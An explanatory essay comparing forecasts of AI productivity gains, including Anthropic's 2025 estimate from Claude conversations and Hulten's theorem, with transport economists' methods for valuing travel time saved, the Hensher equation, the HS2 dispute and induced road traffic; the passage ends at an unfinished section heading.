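# Why forecasts of AI productivity gains from time saved may overstate the benefit

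## How does an hour saved with AI become a forecast of economic growth?

Forecasts of how much artificial intelligence (AI) will add to the economy often start with time saved. A researcher estimates how many minutes an AI system saves a worker on a task, works out how much of a country's work consists of such tasks, and scales the saving up to a figure for national output. Transport economists make a similar calculation when they assess a new road or railway, because most of the measured benefit is travel time saved. They have disagreed since the 1960s about how far to trust this calculation. Their disagreements are relevant to AI forecasts, as is research on what people do when something becomes quicker or cheaper to use.

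Suppose an AI system cuts the time an insurance analyst needs to draft a report from three hours to one. Economic growth isn't measured in saved time, so turning the two hours saved into a growth forecast takes several steps.

A *task* here is a piece of work with a recognisable product, such as a report, an invoice or a lesson plan. A *delegated task* is one that a person hands wholly or partly to an AI system. The *gross time saving* is the time the task would take without AI minus the time it takes with AI, not counting time spent writing instructions, checking and correcting. For the analyst it is two hours. Suppose the analyst also spends ten minutes writing instructions and 35 minutes checking the system's figures and repairing a paragraph that misdescribes a policy. Subtracting those 45 minutes leaves a *net time saving* of an hour and a quarter.

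The economic gain depends on how the analyst uses the saved hour. If the analyst writes a second report that a client has been waiting for, the firm sells more, and gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what a country produces, rises. If the analyst goes home early on full pay, GDP stays the same, but *labour productivity*, which is output per hour worked, rises because the same output took fewer hours. If the analyst stays at the desk reading the news, paid hours and output are unchanged, so neither GDP nor measured labour productivity changes.

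Welfare, meaning how well off people are, including their leisure and comfort, is only loosely related to GDP. Catching an early train home is worth something to the analyst, although nobody buys or sells the extra free time. *The Value of Travel Time Savings in Evaluation* makes the same distinction for journeys outside working hours. Someone who regards time purely as a factor of production will value an hour saved at what the traveller can produce in an hour if it becomes extra work, and at nothing if working time stays the same, whereas someone who counts welfare will value it in both cases. Growth forecasts predict output, so they should leave out an hour that becomes leisure.

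Forecasters also use *total factor productivity* (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. When an employer buys faster machines for its staff, output per hour may rise only because the staff have more capital to work with. TFP rises only if output grows by more than the combined increase in labour and capital.

### Hulten's theorem

The usual calculation starts with an estimate, for each task, of the proportion of time that AI saves. It then weights each task by its share of working time and of wages, and adds up the results. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, reduces the matter to two quantities, the fraction of tasks that AI affects and the average cost saving on them. It is not obvious that anyone is entitled to add savings on thousands of unlike tasks in this way, in an economy where every firm buys from other firms and workers change jobs. The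 licence comes from a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Baqaee and Farhi (2017), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, write it as

$$d\log \text{TFP} = \sum_i \lambda_i \, d\log A_i$$

Here $A_i$ is the productivity of producer $i$, $d\log$ stands for a small proportional change, and $\lambda_i$ is the producer's sales divided by GDP. If a producer with sales equal to 2% of GDP becomes 1% more productive, the economy's TFP rises by 0.02%.

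AI that saves labour needs a slightly different weight. Baqaee and Farhi explain that when a change makes one input more effective, the right $\lambda$ is the producer's spending on that input as a share of GDP. For labour, that spending is the wages of the workers affected. Wages make up only part of GDP, so these weights give the rise in TFP. To forecast labour productivity instead, a forecaster uses each task's share of the total wage bill. This is equivalent to dividing the TFP figure by labour's share of national income, and it assumes that firms keep buying equipment for their more productive workers until capital has grown in proportion to output.

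For a small change in a perfectly competitive economy, wages or sales are enough to calculate the effect on output. How easily buyers can find substitutes, how complicated the supply chains are, and how fast labour and capital can move don't matter in this case, though Baqaee lists them among the factors that seem relevant in an essay for EconomicDynamics (2021). The example of a single worker with two kinds of work shows why they don't.

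Suppose the worker spends a fraction $t$ of the day on reports and the rest on everything else, and produces $y = F(At,\, 1-t)$, where $A$ is drafting speed and $F$ has constant returns to scale (double both arguments and output doubles). Let $A$ rise a little. Output changes by

$$dy = F_1\, t\, dA + (A F_1 - F_2)\, dt$$

where $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the values of slightly more report-writing and slightly more of everything else. The term in $dA$ is the direct effect, more reports from the same drafting time. The term in $dt$ is the effect of rearranging the day. But a worker who had already planned the day well could gain nothing by moving a minute from one kind of work to the other, which means that $AF_1 = F_2$, and the rearranging term vanishes. Constant returns then give $y = AF_1 t + F_2(1-t) = AF_1$, and so

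$$\frac{dy}{y} = t\,\frac{dA}{A}$$

A 1% gain in drafting speed raises output by 1% multiplied by the share of the day spent drafting. Economists call this an envelope argument. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026), a draft by an economist at the AI evaluation organisation METR, derives the same formula for a worker who divides time between two tasks. For a whole economy, the argument relies on competitive prices instead of a well-planned day. Under those prices, the same labour earns the same in every use, so shifting a little of it between uses does not change output.

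If analysts earn 2% of all wages and spend 20% of their hours drafting reports, drafting accounts for 0.4% of the national wage bill. A better template that cut nine minutes from a three-hour draft, a 5% saving, would raise labour productivity by about 0.02%. Hulten's theorem is a very good approximation for changes of that size.

For large savings, such as a cut from three hours to one, forecasters can extend the formula by taking the natural logarithm of the old time divided by the new. For the analysts this is ln 3, or 1.10. Multiplying 0.4% by 1.10 gives a gain of 0.44%, or 0.044% a year if it arrives evenly over ten years. That calculation uses the gross saving. With the net saving, which counts the 45 minutes spent instructing the AI and checking its work, the report takes an hour and three quarters, so the logarithm falls to 0.54 and the gain halves to 0.22%.

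The logarithm is also exact only if people keep spending the same share of their time on the task after it becomes faster. The analysts would still spend 20% of their hours drafting and would produce three times as many reports. If the number of reports instead grows only as fast as the rest of the economy's work, the same speed-up is worth about 0.27%. The technology is the same in both cases, so the gap between the two figures comes from how much use people have for more reports.

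Baqaee and Farhi point out that the theorem is only a first-order approximation. It stays exact for large changes only in the special case economists call Cobb-Douglas, where spending shares never change. They compare the retailer Walmart with the whole of American electricity production. A large failure of the electricity supply would do far more damage than a large failure at Walmart, because Walmart's shoppers could go to another shop. But the theorem predicts the same damage from an equal shock to either, because each had sales of roughly 4% of GDP.

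Cunningham's figures show that the effect of the *elasticity of substitution*, a measure of how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, grows quickly with the size of the saving. A speed-up of 1.1 times on half of a person's working time raises output by 4.8% if tasks cannot substitute for one another at all, and by 5.0% if they are fairly good substitutes, with an elasticity of two. A speed-up of five times on a tenth of the time raises output by 8.7% in the first case and 40% in the second, so an estimate of the gain could be wrong by a factor of more than four even if the time saved were known exactly.

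### Anthropic's estimate of November 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, reported a fivefold speed-up. In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, its researchers Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory extended the calculation from individual chats to national growth, and they showed enough of their working for a reader to follow each step.

For each of 100,000 anonymised Claude.ai conversations, Anthropic researchers had Claude estimate how many hours a competent professional with the relevant skills, background and tools would have needed to do the work without AI, and how many minutes the user spent doing it with AI. By these estimates, the work would have taken about 1.4 hours on average, at a cost of $55 in wages, and AI cut the time by about 80%. The saving was 20% for checking diagnostic images and about 95% for compiling information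 from reports. At the extreme, Claude estimated that users spent 11 minutes on curriculum work that would take a teacher four and a half hours.

Tamkin and McCrory then matched the conversations to O*NET, an American catalogue of occupations and their tasks, and took the median time estimate for each task. They also had Claude estimate how much of a working week each task fills. It estimated that programmers, for instance, spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code and 15% analysing and rewriting programs. They took each occupation's share of the national wage bill from official statistics for May 2024. They expressed the saving on each task as a logarithm, as in the example of the analysts, and cautiously assumed no saving on tasks that never appeared in the sample.

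The total was an extra 1.8% a year of US labour productivity growth over ten years. That would roughly double the recent rate, as productivity has grown by 1.8% a year since 2019. It has averaged 2.1% a year since 1947. Using a labour share of 0.64, Anthropic put the matching gain in total factor productivity at 1.1% a year. Software developers contributed 19% of the total, followed by general and operations managers with about 6%. Restaurants, construction and retail contributed little, mostly because few of their tasks appeared in the chats.

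Growth of 1.8% a year for ten years totals about 18% in logarithms, and an 80% cut in time has a logarithm of 1.61. If every affected task had the average saving, the whole forecast would therefore rest on tasks that fill about 11% of paid working time, weighted by wages. The forecast could hold even if the rest of the nation's work stayed the same, but it requires savings on the affected tasks nearly as large as Claude estimated, and an economy that can use several times as much of what those tasks produce. Cunningham objects to the second requirement. Savings of 80% are far outside the range of small changes, so the total follows only if people keep their time shares constant, and Cunningham guesses that people are using AI for tasks they would not otherwise do.

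Anthropic tested the time estimates in two ways. In one, the researchers took 1,800 conversations whose users had agreed to share them and varied the wording of the question, asking about a "skilled professional" in one version and an "employee with appropriate skills" in another. The answers agreed closely, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 on a logarithmic scale. This is evidence that the model is consistent, but consistent estimates can still be wrong.

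The more demanding test used 1,000 software tasks from open-source projects that had recorded both the developers' advance estimates and the actual times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given only the title and description of each task. Its estimates had a rank correlation with the actual times of 0.44, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering and 0 none. Developers who knew the code scored 0.50, so by this measure Claude was "only slightly worse", as Anthropic puts it. The gap was wider, at 0.46 against 0.67, for correlations between the logarithms of the times, which are closer to what enters the growth calculation. Giving Claude ten worked examples with their true times raised its logarithmic correlation to 0.48 but lowered its rank correlation to 0.39.

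A correlation measures how well Claude's estimates put tasks in order, but not whether the estimates are too high or too low overall. If Claude doubled every estimate, all of these correlations would stay the same, but the growth forecast would change. If the true unaided times were half of Claude's estimates, an 80% saving would shrink to 60%, and the contribution to growth would fall by more than two fifths. Anthropic did find that Claude tended to overestimate times, making short tasks too long and long tasks too short. The software test also did not check the other half of the ratio, the time people spend when they use AI. Anthropic asked Claude to allow for reading, reviewing and carrying out suggestions, but Claude had only the transcript, which would not show an analyst spending the next morning correcting the draft. Anthropic acknowledges this and notes that randomised trials have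 typically found smaller savings, ranging from 56% to below zero. It gives unseen work outside the chat as one possible reason and the older models in those trials as another. The 80% is therefore closer to a gross saving, before that unseen work is subtracted, than to a net one.

The calculation also assumes that the whole US economy will be using Claude or similar systems for all the tasks in the sample by the end of ten years. The estimated gain is proportional to adoption, so if only half of the relevant work had moved to AI by then, the 1.8% would become 0.9%. The researchers also held AI at the ability of the models in their sample, although they expected rapid improvement, so they suggest that the figure might turn out to be an approximate lower bound. They state that "this isn't a prediction of the future". Anthropic places the figure towards the upper end of recent estimates, and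 Acemoglu used the same theorem to estimate much smaller gains. In January 2026, Anthropic lowered its figure to between 1.0 and 1.2 percentage points to allow for tasks at which Claude fails, as The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports.

### Four links between the saving and the forecast

A forecast of this kind may need several corrections, including one for failure rates. Four steps connect the analyst's two hours to a national growth rate, and each corresponds to part of the mathematics.

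1. The saving is real. The time ratio in the formula has to compare the whole job with AI, including instructions, checks and repairs, with the way the same person would have done the same job without it.

2. The worker uses the freed time. In Baqaee and Farhi's model the supply of labour is fixed and every market clears, so an hour that one task no longer needs goes straight into another. The analyst reading the news at the desk cannot occur in that model.

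3. The new use is as valuable as the old. This is the condition $AF_1 = F_2$ from the worker's day, and it holds for the first few minutes moved. Whether it holds for the hundredth hour depends on what is left to do. It can also fail from the start if prices are a poor guide to value: in an economy with monopolies or other distortions, Baqaee's essay explains, moving resources about changes output even to a first approximation, and the change may be in either direction.

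4. Individual savings add up. Hulten's formula is a plain sum, with no term for what happens when a great many tasks speed up together. Baqaee and Farhi show that once changes are large such terms appear, and that the effect of improving two producers at once is not the sum of improving each alone. An insurer whose analysts write reports three times as fast may find that the committee which reads them still meets on Thursdays.

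Because the links form a chain, shortfalls multiply. For illustration, if each of the four links held at 80%, a forecast of 1.8% a year would fall to about 0.7%, even though no single correction would look large. The size of each link has to be estimated from evidence, and it can exceed 100%. AI may improve the quality of a report as well as the speed of writing it, or free an analyst for work worth more than drafting. In either case, the time saved would understate the gain.

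Transport is a good place to look for some of that evidence, because its economists have long used the same arithmetic to assess large public investments, and roads, unlike ten-year forecasts about AI, have been open long enough to check the results. They multiply the minutes saved by the number of travellers and by a value per minute. Time savings have made up around 80% of the monetised benefits of major British road schemes, according to Mackie and colleagues, while Wardman, Laird and colleagues put the share at 72% for a package of national highway improvements appraised in 2006. In the Department for Transport's *Transport Appraisal Review* (2026), an expert panel still places travel-time savings at the core of many appraisals. The assumptions are also similar to those behind the AI forecasts. *Values of Travel Time Savings in the UK* (Mackie, Wardman and colleagues, 2003) lists the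 conditions under which an hour saved on a business trip is worth an hour's wage, including that markets are competitive and that all of the released time goes into work. Metz (2008), in *The Myth of Travel Time Saving*, doubts that travellers save any time in the long run. The road regulator ORR's *Annual assessment of National Highways' performance*, for the year to March 2026, covers 11 English road schemes with five-year evaluations. Eight were not on track to deliver the value for money that their planners had expected, and many had fallen short of the forecast savings in journey time. The parallel with AI is imperfect, since 46% of the time benefits in the 2006 package went to car journeys outside work, including commuting, where a saving need not add anything to GDP. The nearest comparison for AI in the workplace is with journeys that people make as part of their jobs.

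## How do transport economists value an hour saved at work?

Economists call the money that an hour saved is worth, whether to a person, an employer or society, the *value of time*. Because time can't be stored, a passenger whose train arrives twenty minutes early has to use those minutes for something else, and the saving is worth the difference in value between that use and sitting on the train. Fosgerau's *Automation and the Value of Time in Passenger Transport* traces the theory to a handful of papers, beginning with Gary Becker's in 1965 and ending with DeSerpa's in 1971. They treat time as a budget that people divide among activities, much as they divide income among goods. Unlike income, the budget never grows. The International Transport Forum's *What is the Value of Saving Travel Time?* cites Becker's remark, on accepting the Nobel prize in 1992, that progress had multiplied the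 goods people can buy but not the 24 hours a day they have to enjoy them.

Fosgerau's version of the theory has a person who cares about consumption $C$, leisure $t_L$, time at work $t_W$ and time driving $t_D$, who earns an after-tax wage $w$, and who cannot make the drive shorter than the road allows. Suppose a new road takes a minute off the drive and the person works for that minute instead. The person gains a minute's pay, and also swaps the experience of driving for the experience of working. In money, per unit of time, the saving is worth

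$$w + \frac{U_{t_W}}{U_C} - \frac{U_{t_D}}{U_C}$$

where each $U$ is the extra satisfaction from slightly more of the thing in its subscript, and dividing by $U_C$ turns satisfaction into money. If working and driving are equally pleasant, the last two terms cancel and the value is the wage. Taking the minute as leisure gives the same answer, because somebody who has already balanced work against leisure values a little more of either equally. And if the person can do something useful in the car, with a productivity $\alpha$ relative to doing it elsewhere, the value in the simplest case falls to $(1-\alpha)w$.

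Estimates of the value of private travel time are below the wage. Fosgerau cites a review of 389 European studies that put the value of non-business travel time at 32% to 64% of the gross wage. This is close to the after-tax wage but somewhat below it, so Fosgerau infers that most people find driving more pleasant than working.

Economists value travel on an employer's business differently from other travel because the employer is paying for the time. Commuting counts as the traveller's own time. *Worthwhile Use of Travel Time and Applications in the United Kingdom*, by Dekker, Stead and Batley, gives the former official British values of an hour saved, in 2014 prices, as £25.47 for business travel, £7.62 for commuting and £6.77 for other private travel.

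### The cost-saving approach

The traditional method values an hour of business travel saved at the full cost of employing the traveller for that hour, which is the gross wage plus other employment costs such as national insurance and pension contributions. Fowkes (2001), in *Principles of valuing business travel time savings*, mentions desk space, computers, tools and uniforms as costs that could also be counted, and notes that British policy had followed the method for about thirty years. In the 1980s the usual addition was 36.5% of the wage, which would value an hour saved by someone earning £30 an hour at about £41.

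The justification will be familiar from the AI forecasts. A firm in a competitive market hires people until the last hour of labour brings in just what it costs. An hour saved therefore produces output worth that cost, either in the same firm or, if the firm lets the worker go, in another. Dekker, Batley and colleagues (2025), in *Updating the Value of Travel Time*, spell out what has to be true for this to work:

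- Output depends only on working time, with buildings and equipment fixed.
- Markets for goods and labour are perfectly competitive, so that the cost of an hour equals the value of what it produces.
- Every additional minute of work produces something, however short it is.
- All the time released goes into work and none into leisure.
- Travel time is itself unproductive.
- The employee neither likes nor dislikes travelling for work.

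None of these is quite true, and the resulting errors can understate or overstate the benefit. Fowkes, Marks and Nash (1986), in *The value of business travel time savings*, point out that a monopoly holds back output, so an hour of its labour produces something worth more to buyers than the hour costs. The method therefore understates the benefit for such a firm. It overstates the benefit when unemployment is high, because the economy already has more working time than it can use. Fowkes and colleagues also found that only 45% of the business travellers they surveyed worked fixed hours, so it was unclear whether an earlier train meant more work for the rest.

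### The Hensher equation

In 1977 the transport economist David Hensher proposed a way to drop the assumptions about leisure, unproductive travel and the employee's feelings. Fowkes and colleagues later put the idea into the form that economists now call the Hensher equation:

$$\text{value} = (1 - r - pq)\,MP + MPF + (1 - r)\,VW + r\,VL$$

- $r$ is the proportion of the saved travel time that the traveller takes as leisure.
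- $p$ is the proportion of the saved travel time that the traveller would have spent working on the way.
- $q$ is the productivity of that work relative to work at the workplace.
- $MP$ is the marginal product of labour, the value of what one more hour of work produces.
- $MPF$ is the value of extra output because the traveller arrives less tired.
- $VW$ is what an hour at the workplace is worth to the employee, relative to an hour of travelling and leaving pay aside.
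- $VL$ is what an hour of leisure is worth to the employee, again relative to an hour of travelling.

The terms in $MP$ and $MPF$ measure the benefit to the employer, and the terms in $VW$ and $VL$ measure the benefit to the employee. Only the employer's terms count in a forecast of output. Setting $p$, $r$, $MPF$ and $VW$ to zero leaves only $MP$, which is the cost-saving approach again.

If a train journey becomes an hour shorter, with $r = 0.4$, $p = 0.3$ and $q = 0.9$, the traveller spends 24 of the 60 minutes saved at home and 36 in the office. On the slower train, the traveller would have worked for 18 of those 60 minutes at 90% efficiency, equivalent to 16.2 minutes in the office. The employer's net gain is therefore 36 minus 16.2, or 19.8 minutes, which is 33% of the hour. If an hour of the traveller's work produces £40, the employer gains £13.20. If the traveller would pay £10 to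 swap an hour on the train for an hour at home, is indifferent between train and office, and arrives no fresher, the traveller gains 0.4 times £10, or £4, and the total value is £17.20.

The employer can even lose from a faster journey. If a traveller would have worked all the way on the train and spends all the time saved at home, then $r = 1$ and $pq$ is close to 1, so the bracket is negative.

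Few governments have used the whole equation, because $VW$ and $MPF$ are so hard to measure. Dekker and colleagues report values that Batley and co-workers calculated for the other terms in 2023, using a British survey from 2014–15. The first row of the table gives $p^*$, the share of the whole journey that people spent working.

| | Car | Rail |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the whole journey spent working ($p^*$) | 11% | 46% |
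| Share of the saved time that would have gone on work ($p$) | 10% | 20% |
| Relative productivity of that work ($q$) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Share of the saved time taken as leisure ($r$) | 45% | 57% |
| Value of an hour saved, as a share of $MP$, if $r$ is zero | 91% | 80% |
| Value of an hour saved, as a share of $MP$, with $r$ as in the survey | 53% | 35% |

Working on the train reduces the value of time saved on a rail journey by a fifth, because some of that time was already productive. Spending saved time on leisure reduces the value by a further 45 percentage points, even after counting what the leisure is worth to the traveller. How people use the saved time therefore affects its value much more than the work they were already doing on the train.

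Whether to count $r$ at all is disputed. Batley, Mackie and Wardman, three transport economists at Leeds, argued for setting it to zero in a peer review for the British government, *Review of the value of time assumptions for business travellers on HS2*. They reason that employers and white-collar staff bargain over hours over the years, and that the outcome is unlikely to depend on the speed of a particular train. On this view, an employee who gets home early this month will be doing something else for the firm by next year. This is plausible for a large and visible change but less so for a small one, since an employer can hardly bargain over time it doesn't know about. Consultants who studied the long-run effects of faster trains in 2009 thought savings of up to 20 minutes highly unlikely to affect anyone's salary.

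### Laptops on trains

The argument became political with High Speed 2 (HS2), a railway then planned to link London with the Midlands and the north of England. Most of its expected benefits to travellers came from business trips, which the Department for Transport valued by the cost-saving approach. In a May 2013 report, the National Audit Office, which scrutinises British public spending, noted opponents' complaint that the approach's assumptions were unrealistic for rail, in a passage reprinted by The Register (2013). That September, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee objected that the calculation assumed business travellers "cannot and do not work on trains using modern technology" (UK Parliament, *High speed 2 report*).

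The critics had evidence from a 2009 survey, described in the *Review of the value of time assumptions for business travellers on HS2* by the department's own Strategy Unit. About 80% of business travellers worked on the train, for 57% of the time on average, so work took up 46% of all business travel time by rail. They rated their work as 97% as efficient as in the office. Based on what travellers said they would do with a shorter journey, a train ten minutes faster would add only 0.75 minutes to the average traveller's working time. Dekker, Stead and Batley give the survey's values as $p = 0.41$, $q = 0.97$ and $r = 0.52$, which leave about 8% of the marginal product in the Hensher equation, compared with 100% under the cost-saving approach.

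Defenders of the method replied that the critics had considered the whole journey, while appraisal values only the time saved. Lyons (2008), in *A comment on ‘The Myth of Travel Time Saving’*, had already called confusing the two a misconception, though Lyons was critical of the official method. Consider a passenger with an hour's work to do on a two-hour train. If the journey shrinks to an hour and a half, the passenger still finishes the work and spends less time looking out of the window, so $p$ is zero even though half the original journey was productive. Batley, Mackie and Wardman accept that $p$ is one for someone who works from departure to arrival. For passengers who work for only part of the journey, they say, the share of the journey spent working does not determine $p$.

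The defence therefore depends on whether $p$ is smaller than $p^*$. In the 2009 survey it was only slightly smaller (41% against 46%), which gives the defenders little support. In the 2014–15 data it was less than half as large (20% against 46%), which favours them. But both sets of figures rely on travellers' own reports, and Hensher found that people exaggerate how much they work on journeys so as not to seem lazy. The assumption about leisure remains a problem either way, because $r$ accounted for more than half the loss in the 2009 survey.

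The Strategy Unit suggested testing the HS2 case with business values cut to between a half and two-thirds of the official figure. It advised against changing the official figure itself, because counting work done on trains also raises the value of a less crowded train, where a passenger can sit down and open a laptop. The HS2 calculation had left that out. Batley, Mackie and Wardman agreed about crowding. They doubted that anyone could estimate $p$, $q$ and $r$ robustly for a change in travel time, and recommended a simpler adjustment for lost work alone.

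### Asking people what they would pay

The department avoided the problem by commissioning a national study of *willingness to pay* in 2014–15 from the engineering firm Arup, the Institute for Transport Studies at Leeds and the research company Accent. People chose between hypothetical journeys, some faster and some cheaper, and the researchers inferred a value of time from their choices. In principle, this single value includes everything in the Hensher equation as well as benefits outside it, such as the firm no longer needing to book a hotel room.

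Both employers and employees are imperfect sources for these values. The employer pays for the trip, but the person who answers the telephone may know little about it, while the employee knows the trip but is spending someone else's money. The researchers surveyed both, found broadly similar values, and relied on the employees because they had surveyed many more of them. The average value for an hour of business travel was £18.23, or 72% of the old figure. Values for manual workers, who can do little of their job while travelling, were close to the cost-saving figure, and those for office workers were lower. The self-employed also gave lower values than employees, which makes sense if they take the saved time as leisure.

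The new values for travel time favoured HS2 rather than its critics, because they were higher for longer trips and HS2 is a long-distance railway. They ranged from £5.39 an hour on trips of under five miles to £28.62 on trips of a hundred miles or more. They raised HS2's ratio of benefits to costs from 1.8 to 2.0, and a separate change in how the department valued waiting brought it back to 1.9. The roads programme for 2015–20, by contrast, lost a third of the value of its business time savings, and its initial benefit-cost ratio fell from 4.6 to 4.0.

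More surprisingly, people who could work on the way valued a faster journey no less than those who could not. Dekker, Stead and Batley do not take this as proof that being able to work makes no difference. Busy people may be both more likely to work on the train and more eager to get off it, and these two tendencies would mask each other in the data. Respondents may also have been thinking about the hypothetical choice rather than what they were doing on the real journey.

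In 1984 Fowkes and colleagues telephoned 311 organisations and asked whether staff could take a train between London and Newcastle that saved an hour on the round trip, if it cost £5, £20 or £50 extra. For senior staff, the typical organisation would pay more than the hour cost it in wages and overheads, and so more than the cost-saving approach would suggest. Travellers, asked separately about spending their own money, cared very much about when the time was saved. In one of the two samples, they valued savings before 6.30 in the morning about four times as much as savings later in the day. Fowkes and colleagues concluded that the cost-saving approach gave roughly the right values for their samples, although they found no empirical support for its assumptions. The approach's errors can offset one another, but they may not do so for a different kind of time saving.

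The amount employees say they would pay to save time at work may reflect both the firm's extra production and their own comfort. Only the production counts toward GDP, which is a drawback of using willingness to pay to forecast output. The Hensher equation is harder to estimate but values the two separately.

### Are sixty single minutes worth an hour?

A junction improvement that saves one minute on each of a million business trips saves 16,667 hours. At £18.23 an hour, the department would value that at about £304,000, the same as a scheme that saved a full hour for 16,667 travellers. Many people find this absurd, since a driver who reaches a meeting a minute early does nothing with the minute. Some have proposed excluding savings below a certain size from the calculation.

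Fosgerau calls it nonsensical to value small and large time savings at different rates, because any large project is also a series of small ones. A road improvement that saves ten minutes could be built in ten stages that save one minute each. If saving one minute were worth nothing, the road would be worthless when built in stages, but would have the value of ten minutes saved when built all at once. Drivers may have no use for an extra minute today because their appointments are already fixed, but over the years they make new appointments and can plan around the time saved.

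Surveys, however, keep finding that people value each minute less when the saving is small than when it is large. In the 2014–15 study, the effect was strong enough that the value of an hour depended on the size of saving the researchers assumed. They chose ten minutes, in line with practice in Denmark and Sweden. Fosgerau attributes the pattern to reference points, meaning that people judge a change against their usual journey and tend to ignore small differences. In the long run they get used to the new journey, so on this view the lower value comes from a flaw in the survey method and doesn't show that small savings are worth less per minute.

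I find no way to make the ten-stage road come out differently, and for a road the argument is persuasive.

The value of a small time saving depends on how regular it is. A driver who saves the same minute on the same road every day can set the alarm a minute later. AI may save a worker four minutes on an email before lunch and six on a spreadsheet after it, but at unpredictable times, which will make those minutes harder to plan around than one free hour on a Friday.

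### The equation applied to a delegated task

The Hensher equation was made for trains, but its terms also apply to a task that a worker hands to an AI system. The numbers below are invented for illustration. The insurance analyst whose report took three hours now saves 75 minutes, net of the time spent instructing the system and checking its draft.

Here $r$ is the share of the freed time that the analyst takes as leisure, whether by going home early or by reading the news at the desk. Surveys would be needed to measure it among real workers. Suppose it is 0.2, or 15 minutes.

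The product $pq$ represents whatever the analyst produced by doing the task in person, apart from the report, which exists either way. An analyst who drafts by hand reads the policy files closely and remembers them when a client calls. Suppose the analyst would have spent 30 of the 75 minutes on this reading, so $p = 0.4$, and each minute of it was worth half a minute of ordinary work, so $q = 0.5$. Then $pq = 0.2$, and the employer loses the equivalent of another 15 minutes.

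That leaves 60% of the marginal product, so a gross saving of 120 minutes, or 75 net, yields 45 minutes of extra work. If the analyst's work is worth £40 an hour, the employer gains £30, not the £80 implied by the gross saving. The remaining terms could raise or lower the total. $MPF$ is positive if the analyst ends the day fresher, and negative if checking a machine's figures is more tiring than writing one's own. $VW$ is positive if the analyst prefers the new work to drafting, though this adds to welfare, not output.

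The dispute over laptops applies here too. The value of $p$ depends on the particular minutes that the AI removes, not on how much an analyst learns from an average hour of drafting. If the AI takes over the formatting and the analyst still reads the files, $p$ is close to zero and almost nothing is lost, but if it takes over the reading, $p$ may be close to one.

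## Does faster travel save time, or does it lead to more travel?

The Hensher equation accounts for saved travel time spent on work or leisure, but not on more travel. In 2008 David Metz, a former chief scientist at Britain's Department for Transport, argued that in the long run people spend all the time they save on more travel. If he is right, the minutes saved on a trip are a poor guide to how much time people will have for anything else, and the minutes AI saves on a task may be just as poor a guide.

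### Metz's argument

Metz starts from the premise that if new roads and railways save a great deal of travel time, surveys of how people spend their time should show it. One such survey, Britain's National Travel Survey, has collected seven-day travel diaries since 1972–73.

By the mid-2000s the average person in the survey travelled for 385 hours a year, or just over an hour a day, and that figure had changed little in 30 years. Over the same period car ownership more than doubled and the average distance travelled rose by 60%. The number of trips stayed fairly constant, so the extra distance came from longer trips. Surveys in other countries also give averages of about 1.0 to 1.1 hours a day, although in the United States daily travel time grew by about two minutes each year between 1983 and 2001.

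Meanwhile Britain had spent around £100 billion on its roads in 20 years, largely because of the time they were expected to save, and Metz asks what happened to that time. One possible answer is that people would have spent even longer travelling without the new roads. Metz replies that annual spending varied between £3.5 billion and £6.4 billion, and that the travel-time figures show no matching changes. This is a weak test, because one year's new roads add little to the network and people take years to change jobs or move house in response. The effect of changes in spending would be hard to see even if the roads did save time.

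Metz concludes that people use higher speeds to gain *access*, a wider choice of places they can reach in the time they are willing to spend. Someone in a village who buys a car may save a few minutes getting to the village shop, but soon discovers the supermarket in town. On this view, time savings are real but temporary, their long-run value is zero, and the value of a road is the value of the new destinations it lets people reach. Each new destination also adds less than the one before. Metz infers from a British competition inquiry that shoppers gain enough from a third supermarket within a 15-minute drive to justify the regulator stepping in, but not from a fourth.

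Metz could find no study that had directly tested whether faster trips reduce the total time people spend travelling. Metz estimated that saving five minutes on a regular two-way commute would cut the average person's annual travel time by about 10%, enough for a well-designed diary survey to detect.

### How a wider road attracts traffic

*Induced demand* is extra use of something that occurs because it has become faster or cheaper to use. Road planners call it induced traffic and measure it as the extra distance vehicles travel because of a new road.

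Suppose a council widens a congested road into a town. On the first morning the traffic moves faster. Drivers who had been using back lanes return to the main road, and people who had been leaving home at half past six to beat the traffic start leaving at eight. The later departures add no traffic over the whole day, but they refill the rush hour. Over the following months some shoppers switch to a larger centre further away. Over several years some commuters take jobs in the town or move out to villages where houses are cheaper, and developers build estates and business parks near the junctions.

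This continues until the road is slow enough to put off the next driver. Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, write the stopping point as

$$P(Q) = \frac{C(R,Q)}{Q}$$

Here $Q$ is the total distance driven in a city, $R$ is the length of its traffic lanes, $P(Q)$ is the most that anyone would give, in time and money, for one more kilometre of driving, and $C(R,Q)$ is the total cost of all the driving. The left side falls as driving increases, because people make their most valuable trips first. The right side, the average cost of a kilometre, rises because of congestion. Adding lanes lowers the average cost for any given amount of driving, so driving grows until the two sides are equal again. If a great many people would drive more when trips became slightly quicker, the new speed will be close to the old one.

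Early British appraisals left all this out because they assumed that a new road would not change where people's trips began and ended. The government put the question to its Standing Advisory Committee on Trunk Road Assessment (SACTRA) and published the answer on 19 December 1994, according to Hansard (1994), the record of Parliament. *Travel Behaviour Reconsidered in an Era of Decarbonisation* (Metz, 2024) reports that SACTRA suggested an elasticity of traffic with respect to travel time of about −0.5 in the short term and −1.0 in the long term. At these values, a 10% cut in travel time adds roughly 5% to traffic at first and roughly 10% later. Drivers therefore spend about half of the time saved on more driving at first, and perhaps all of it eventually.

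VTPI, a Canadian transport research institute, quotes the committee as calling the matter "of profound importance to the value-for-money assessment of the road programme". On a road near capacity, even a little extra traffic slows everyone down and reduces the time savings that planners had counted for existing drivers. The extra traffic can also cancel other benefits. Metz's 2008 paper cites a study of nine new urban main roads on which the accident rate fell by 18% but induced traffic averaged 16%, so the number of accidents hardly changed.

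Planners underestimated traffic on the bypass around Newbury, a town in southern England. Their "worst case" allowed for 10% induced traffic, but five years after the road opened, an official evaluation found flows up to twice those predicted. Some of the excess may not have been induced, since forecasts can also be wrong about economic growth or which routes drivers prefer, but the excess was many times larger than the planners' worst case. Metz's book cites a 2017 study by Sloman, Hopkinson and Taylor of 13 English road schemes. It found that traffic had grown by an average of 7% more than the background rate three to seven years after opening, and by 47% more after eight to 20 years.

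### Separating cause from correlation

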